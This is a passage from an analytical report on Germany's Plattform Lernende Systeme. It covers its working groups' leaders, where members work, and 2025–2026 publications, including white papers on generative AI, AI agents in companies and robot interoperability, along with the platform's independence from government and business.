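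Questions about data are split between the subgroups. The security subgroup covers privacy, while law and ethics covers whether there should be a legal right to own data. Most disputes about training data would involve both issues, so the subgroups can hardly work on them separately.

By the end of 2022, WG 3 had also carried out two of its plans from 2020. In response to the European Union's draft AI Act, it produced a scale of risk levels to show when the use of AI needs regulation from the outset. In February 2022, it held its planned mock trial in Berlin about who is liable when a self-driving vehicle causes damage. The platform had organised an earlier mock trial with Leibniz University Hannover, in Karlsruhe in September 2021, about whether doctors must consult an AI system if a patient wants them to.

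Christoph Bieber and Anne Lauber-Rönsberg took over from Heesen and Rostalski as heads of the law and ethics subgroup on 1 January 2026. Bieber leads a research programme on digital democracy at the Center for Advanced Internet Studies (CAIS) in Bochum, and Lauber-Rönsberg is a legal scholar at Dresden University of Technology. Both had been members of the subgroup since at least 2022, and their predecessors are now ordinary members again. CAIS announced the change on 15 December in *Christoph Bieber Takes Over as Co-leader* (2025) but gave no reason for it. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *Law and Ethics* page lists the new heads, though an older copy listing the previous ones is also still online.

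Houdeau still led the security subgroup with Müller-Quade in autumn 2025, but Plattform Lernende Systeme's undated *IT Security* page now lists Peter Rost of the security company secunet in Houdeau's place. Rost may have taken over only after May 2026. The WG 3 page, which includes interviews from that month, still lists him as an ordinary member, and the platform usually leaves heads out of those lists. The list may also be out of date.

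### The latest co-chairs on record

WG 2 has had one change of leadership since 2022. By autumn 2025, Matthias Peissner of Fraunhofer IAO, previously an ordinary member, had replaced his colleague Wilhelm Bauer as co-leader alongside Elisabeth André. Bauer remains in the group as an ordinary member.

Most of the names in the table come from the 2025 progress report, so they are about a year old. Undated pages on the platform's website confirm the pairs for WG 1, WG 2 and WG 7.

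| Group | Co-chairs | Affiliation | Date of source |
|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, technology and data science | Ute Schmid | University of Bamberg | autumn 2025 |
| | Volker Tresp | LMU Munich | autumn 2025 |
| WG 2, work and human-machine interaction | Elisabeth André | University of Augsburg | autumn 2025 |
| | Matthias Peissner | Fraunhofer IAO | autumn 2025 |
| WG 3, IT security and privacy | Jörn Müller-Quade | KIT and FZI | undated; also autumn 2025 |
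| | Peter Rost | secunet Security Networks | undated, after autumn 2025 |
| WG 3, law and ethics | Christoph Bieber | CAIS | 15 December 2025 |
| | Anne Lauber-Rönsberg | Dresden University of Technology | 15 December 2025 |
| WG 4, innovation, business models and processes | Susanne Boll | University of Oldenburg and OFFIS | autumn 2025 |
| | Corina Apachiţe | AUMOVIO (Continental Automotive Technologies) | autumn 2025 |
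| WG 5, mobility | Claus Bahlmann | Siemens Mobility | autumn 2025 |
| | Tobias Hesse | German Aerospace Center (DLR) | autumn 2025 |
| WG 6, health | Klemens Budde | Charité university hospital, Berlin | autumn 2025 |
| | Karsten Hiltawsky | Dräger and University of Lübeck | autumn 2025 |
| WG 7, learning robotic systems | Jürgen Beyerer | KIT and Fraunhofer IOSB | autumn 2025 |
| | Elsa Kirchner | University of Duisburg-Essen and DFKI | autumn 2025 |

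Six of these sixteen people (André, Müller-Quade, Boll, Hesse, Budde and Beyerer) have led their groups since the beginning.

The English project page on acatech's website is partly out of date. It uses the new name of WG 4 but still lists WG 7 as "Hostile-to-Life Environments". It also lists Anja Karliczek and Karl-Heinz Streibich as chairs of the steering committee, although it describes Streibich as a former president of acatech. Both chairs have been replaced more than once since then, most recently when Claudia Eckert succeeded Jan Wörner on 1 July 2025, according to Plattform Lernende Systeme.

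## Who sits in the groups and what they publish in 2025 and 2026

Researchers hold about three in five places in the working groups, and people from companies about three in ten. Plattform Lernende Systeme describes its members as coming from science, business and society. Society has the smallest share, with unions, charities and other associations holding about one place in twenty, nearly all in the groups on work and health.

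### Where the members work

The groups' members are listed on their web pages, which give no date for the lists, and in the progress report of September 2025. According to a note under the web lists, they are excerpts and include only people who agreed in writing to publication. The web lists also mix old and new entries. The law and ethics list includes the January 2026 change of co-chairs but still places Michael Decker at KIT, while the 2025 report lists him at the Deutsches Museum.

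The table gives both counts, with the website first and the 2025 report second. It leaves out the co-chairs and sorts everyone else by the first employer listed. University hospitals and research organisations such as Fraunhofer and DFKI count as research. Federal and state agencies count as authorities, even if they do research. The column for unions and associations also includes charities, a patient organisation and a health insurer.

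| Group | Research | Companies | Authorities | Unions, associations, other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WG 1, technology and data science | 16 / 14 | 7 / 8 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 23 / 22 |
| WG 2, work and human-machine interaction | 14 / 14 | 7 / 7 | 2 / 2 | 4 / 4 | 27 / 27 |
| WG 3, IT security and privacy | 8 / 7 | 4 / 5 | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 14 |
| WG 3, law and ethics | 17 / 17 | 5 / 3 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 22 / 20 |
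| WG 4, innovation and business models | 9 / 9 | 6 / 7 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 16 / 17 |
| WG 5, mobility | 10 / 10 | 7 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 18 / 17 |
| WG 6, health | 10 / 11 | 2 / 8 | 1 / 1 | 3 / 5 | 16 / 25 |
| WG 7, learning robotic systems | 14 / 14 | 5 / 6 | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 20 / 21 |
| All groups | 98 / 96 | 43 / 50 | 6 / 7 | 8 / 10 | 155 / 163 |

The shares are approximate, and those for WG 6 are the least certain. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 6* page lists only two people from companies, one from Merck and one from Siemens Healthineers. The 2025 report lists eight, including people from B. Braun, BioNTech and Ottobock.

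A few people count twice because they belong to two groups, such as Andrea Martin of IBM, who is in both parts of WG 3. Others have two jobs. Jochen Steil, for example, counts as a researcher at TU Braunschweig, but the website also lists a robotics company for him. These cases don't change the overall picture much, and adding the sixteen co-chairs of 2025, of whom twelve worked in research and four for companies, wouldn't either.

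### Unions in one group, carmakers in another

WG 2 comes closest to the platform's description of itself. Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 2* page lists Oliver Dietrich of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, Nadine Müller of the service union ver.di and Oliver Suchy of the German Trade Union Confederation (DGB). Olivia Trager represents the employers' association BDA. The group also includes two federal institutes, one for occupational safety and one for vocational training. Seven more members work for companies such as TRUMPF, KUKA and Infineon, so the union representatives are not in the majority.

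Ver.di also has a seat in WG 6, as do the Catholic welfare organisation Caritas, the health insurer Techniker Krankenkasse and the Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices (BfArM), which regulates some of the products made by companies in the group. Patients have one representative, Hannelore Loskill of BAG Selbsthilfe, who appears only on the 2025 list.

WG 1 has only researchers and people from companies. This is probably the least important of the gaps in membership, because the group works on the foundations of machine learning. WG 4 has one association, the Münchner Kreis, a forum on digital change.

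The gap matters more in law and ethics, because that subgroup wants society to take part in introducing AI. In 2025, 17 of its 20 ordinary members were academics, and the other three worked for Deutsche Telekom, IBM and SAP. Several of the academics study the public interest, but nobody on the 2025 list represents a consumer association or a digital rights group. The security subgroup's 2025 list does include someone from a public watchdog, Marit Hansen of Schleswig-Holstein's data protection authority, but she isn't on the website.

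Plattform Lernende Systeme's *WG 5* page lists two people from Continental and one each from Bosch, the engineering company IAV and Volkswagen's software company CARIAD. Another member works at the federal office for building and regional planning. The page lists no one from a railway or bus operator, or from an organisation for passengers, cyclists or pedestrians. The group has still considered the people who use the technology, in a white paper on trust in AI-based mobility published in September 2024.

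WG 7 has a similar gap. It now wants robots to work in care and rehabilitation, but the people from ver.di and Caritas who know the care sector sit in WG 6.

Research organisations have the largest contingents. Of the almost 180 people in the groups in September 2025, counting co-chairs, ten came from Fraunhofer institutes and nine from KIT. Infineon had four, spread across WG 1 to WG 4, and a seat on the steering committee. Four people can't dominate the platform, but few other companies can follow so many of its discussions. Nobody on the lists is from OpenAI, Google or Microsoft. That suits a platform meant to strengthen German suppliers, but the groups therefore write about large AI models mostly as users and outside researchers.

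### Fewer white papers, more short formats

The law and ethics subgroup meets about four times a year, according to CAIS. It produces white papers, short overviews, interviews and videos.

The progress report lists eight white papers for 2024 but only two for the first nine months of 2025, along with two discussion papers (Impulspapiere). Part of the difference is timing, because at least one more white paper seems to have followed that autumn. But the platform also said in the report that it wanted more practical examples, explanatory formats and public dialogue.

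These are the publications on record for 2025 and 2026, with translated titles:

| Date | Publication | Format | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | AI in Robotics | white paper | WG 7 |
| June 2025 | Explainable AI | white paper | WG 1 |
| July 2025 | AI in Companies: Perspectives on Cultural Change | discussion paper | WG 2 |
| September 2025 | The AI Act: Its Effects on Medical Devices | discussion paper | WG 6 |
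| September 2025 | Artificial General Intelligence | short overview | members of WG 1 and WG 3 |
| by December 2025 | AI and the modernisation of public administration | white paper | WG 3, law and ethics |
| 2026 | Using Generative AI Responsibly | white paper | WG 2, WG 3 and WG 4 |
| September 2026 | Generative AI and AI Agents in Companies | white paper | WG 2, possibly others |
| October 2026 | Interoperability between Robotic Systems | discussion paper | probably WG 7 |

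Since 2024, manufacturers of AI-based medical devices have had to take account of the EU's AI Act as well as the older regulation on medical devices. In its discussion paper on these devices, WG 6 warned that the extra documentation is hard on start-ups and medium-sized firms, which often lack the specialists for it, and looked for ways to keep products safe without slowing innovation. The group's make-up matters here because its members from companies know these problems at first hand, and some of their employers would benefit from lighter rules.

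The short overviews, called "KI Kompakt", are produced differently from white papers. Two people from the managing office edited the eight-page *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, and three members each contributed expertise and a short statement. The overview explains that researchers, companies and the public mean different things by AGI, and that no accepted test for it exists. It then compares three routes to AGI: ever larger models, hybrid AI, and new approaches such as learning through a physical body.

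The overview also gives the views of eight well-known outsiders, from Sam Altman of OpenAI, who thinks AGI is within reach, to the sceptic Yann LeCun. The platform's own three experts differed less, and none said they expected AGI soon. Kristian Kersting thought that scaling alone would not lead to AGI. Jessica Heesen called superintelligence a thought experiment. Catrin Misselhorn considered a hostile superintelligence unlikely and worried more about the power AI gives to a few. The statements date from September 2025, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

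Plattform Lernende Systeme also publishes for a wider public. Its online map of AI in Germany listed 1,260 applications, 331 research institutions and 733 degree programmes in September 2025. A web special on AI and democracy includes a quiz on recognising deepfakes. In a series of interviews, one member at a time answers three questions. An interview with Martin about generative AI at work appeared in May 2026.

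Members also speak at trade fairs and conferences. At the federal government's Digital Summit in October 2024, Suchy of the DGB discussed the shortage of skilled workers with Andrea Stich of Infineon and two researchers. Unions and employers are more visible on these panels than in the papers' bylines.

### Generative AI and agents in companies

In 2026, the groups published two white papers on generative AI in companies. *Generative KI verantwortungsvoll einsetzen* (Houdeau, Peissner and colleagues, 2026) was probably the first. Plattform Lernende Systeme credits it to members of WG 2, WG 3 and WG 4, an unusually broad mix.

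The paper has 18 authors, led by Detlef Houdeau of WG 3 and Matthias Peissner of WG 2. Sixteen of the 18 were on the groups' lists in 2025. A seventeenth, Daniel Gille, is an outside author from Cyberagentur, the federal agency for cybersecurity research. None of these 17 works for a union or an employers' association, although the paper is about work in companies and WG 2 has four members who do. Those four may have commented on drafts or not had time to take part.

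The paper presents generative AI as a way to connect a company's knowledge and make its employees' experience easier to find. It also describes the risks of data protection problems, invented answers, dependence on the systems and a loss of expertise among staff. It recommends a SWOT analysis (strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats) before introducing a system, and includes worked examples for knowledge management, industry and software development.

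The September paper is about AI agents. According to idw's *KI-Agenten in Unternehmen* (2026), a press release from a German science news service, agents differ from generative AI in how much of a process they handle. Generative AI produces a text, an analysis or a piece of code on request, while an agent works towards a given goal within set limits. It plans the steps, may delegate some of them, evaluates the results and improves them. Agents can also use digital tools and data sources, and could run experiments, handle business processes or adjust production.

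With generative AI, employees spend less time writing and searching and more time checking. With agents, they set goals and limits, monitor a network of agents, and step in when the system is uncertain, goals conflict or a decision affects safety.

Many companies haven't got past pilot projects because the systems are unreliable, hard to control or expensive, or because nobody has settled who is responsible for them. As evidence, the press release cites "a renowned study" in which 95 percent of the companies examined could not show a measurable return. The figure matches a widely reported MIT study from 2025. If that is the source, it was about a year old when the paper came out and is weak evidence about the agents of 2026.

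The main recommendation is to make rules and controls stricter as systems do more on their own, because an agent's mistake can grow as it passes from one step to the next. Companies also need to train people for their new role. Rahild Neuburger of LMU Munich, a member of WG 2 and co-author of the earlier paper, said that employees must decide what to hand over, examine the results critically and know the limits of the AI. She still considers specialist knowledge indispensable.

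The two papers are in tension here, because supervising an agent takes expertise that people usually gain by doing the work themselves. If agents do that work, the loss of expertise that Houdeau and his co-authors warned about would weaken the controls that the September paper relies on. Employees who learned their jobs before agents arrived can probably supervise them, but it is less clear how their successors will gain the expertise to do so.

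In its programme for 2024 and 2025, WG 2 also asked on what basis and within what limits an AI system may give instructions to employees.

### Robots that understand one another

The October paper deals with robots from different manufacturers that are meant to work together. Ciupek (2026) reports in *Interoperabilität*, an article in the German engineering press, that it was presented in Munich on 28 October. WG 7 was probably responsible for the paper, since the two experts quoted are its co-chair Jürgen Beyerer and its member Sirko Straube of DFKI.

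The main example is a fire in a chemical factory, which was also the setting of one of the group's 2019 scenarios. A drone explores the site, a robot dog examines hard-to-reach places, and a vehicle carries material. Today these machines would be hard to use together, because their interfaces differ and some of their operating systems are closed.

idw's *Neue Wege zur Interoperabilität von Robotern* (2026) describes four levels of interoperability:

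- On the technical level, the systems have a connection.
- On the syntactic level, they use compatible data formats.
- On the semantic level, they give the same meaning to the information they exchange.
- On the pragmatic level, they understand what an action will lead to in a particular situation.

Suppose the drone finds a leaking tank. With a connection and a common format, the vehicle receives a message it can read. On the semantic level, it also recognises that the position in the message is dangerous. It needs the pragmatic level to work out that driving past could ignite the gas and to choose another route. According to the paper, robots can coordinate their actions best on this level.

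So far, engineers have mostly relied on standards for interfaces, protocols and data formats. These standards take a lot of work and are inflexible, and agreeing on a format is much easier than agreeing on what the information means for a robot's next move. Beyerer believes large AI models can help on the semantic level and perhaps even on the pragmatic one. Besides language models, the paper considers reasoning models and models that combine language, vision and action. Such a model would interpret each robot's reports using general knowledge from its training and current information about the mission.

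Straube said the robots must also be physically reliable. They can carry out a complex mission together only if they interact dependably and can interpret each other's information. He thinks today's models can already fill some gaps and coordinate robots, and that future models might create new forms of interoperability.

Beyerer and Straube's case is plausible, but engineers can check in advance what a message in a standard's fixed format will do, which they can't do with a model. A model may misread unusual situations, and a fire in a chemical factory creates many of them. Ciupek also mentions unresolved safety and data risks. The proposed next step is for users, robot manufacturers and researchers to work together. That seems sensible, since manufacturers with closed systems would first have to open them.

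### How independent the platform is

In its 2025 report, Plattform Lernende Systeme still calls itself an "independent broker". The research ministry appoints its steering committee, and the minister, Dorothee Bär, wrote one of the report's two forewords. She gave the platform an important role in the government's plans for AI, which include producing ten percent of Germany's economic output with AI by 2030. But she expects it to examine AI developments from an ethical point of view and question them if necessary.

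The platform is also not independent of business. In September 2025, eight of the fourteen steering committee members worked for companies, and none came from a union or another civil society organisation.

Many of the researchers rely on public money as well. DFKI, whose federal framework contract ran until 2022, has people in several groups and on the steering committee. In an interview for the report, Volker Tresp, co-chair of WG 1, called for many more professorships, more research funding and better access to powerful chips. A platform with so many professors was likely to recommend more professorships, though he may well be right that Germany is losing talented people to Zurich, London and North America.

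This doesn't make the advice wrong, and at least in WG 2, the mix of members offers some protection because unions and employers can contradict each other. In groups without such opposing members, readers have more reason to ask who would benefit from a recommendation.

It is harder to tell whether the groups have influenced policy. The progress report lists publications, events and online formats, which are signs of activity. To show influence, one would have to trace a law or funding programme to a group's proposal, not just find similar ideas in both. For example, WG 3's scale of risk levels resembles the EU AI Act's approach, but the EU's draft already sorted systems by risk before the group responded to it.
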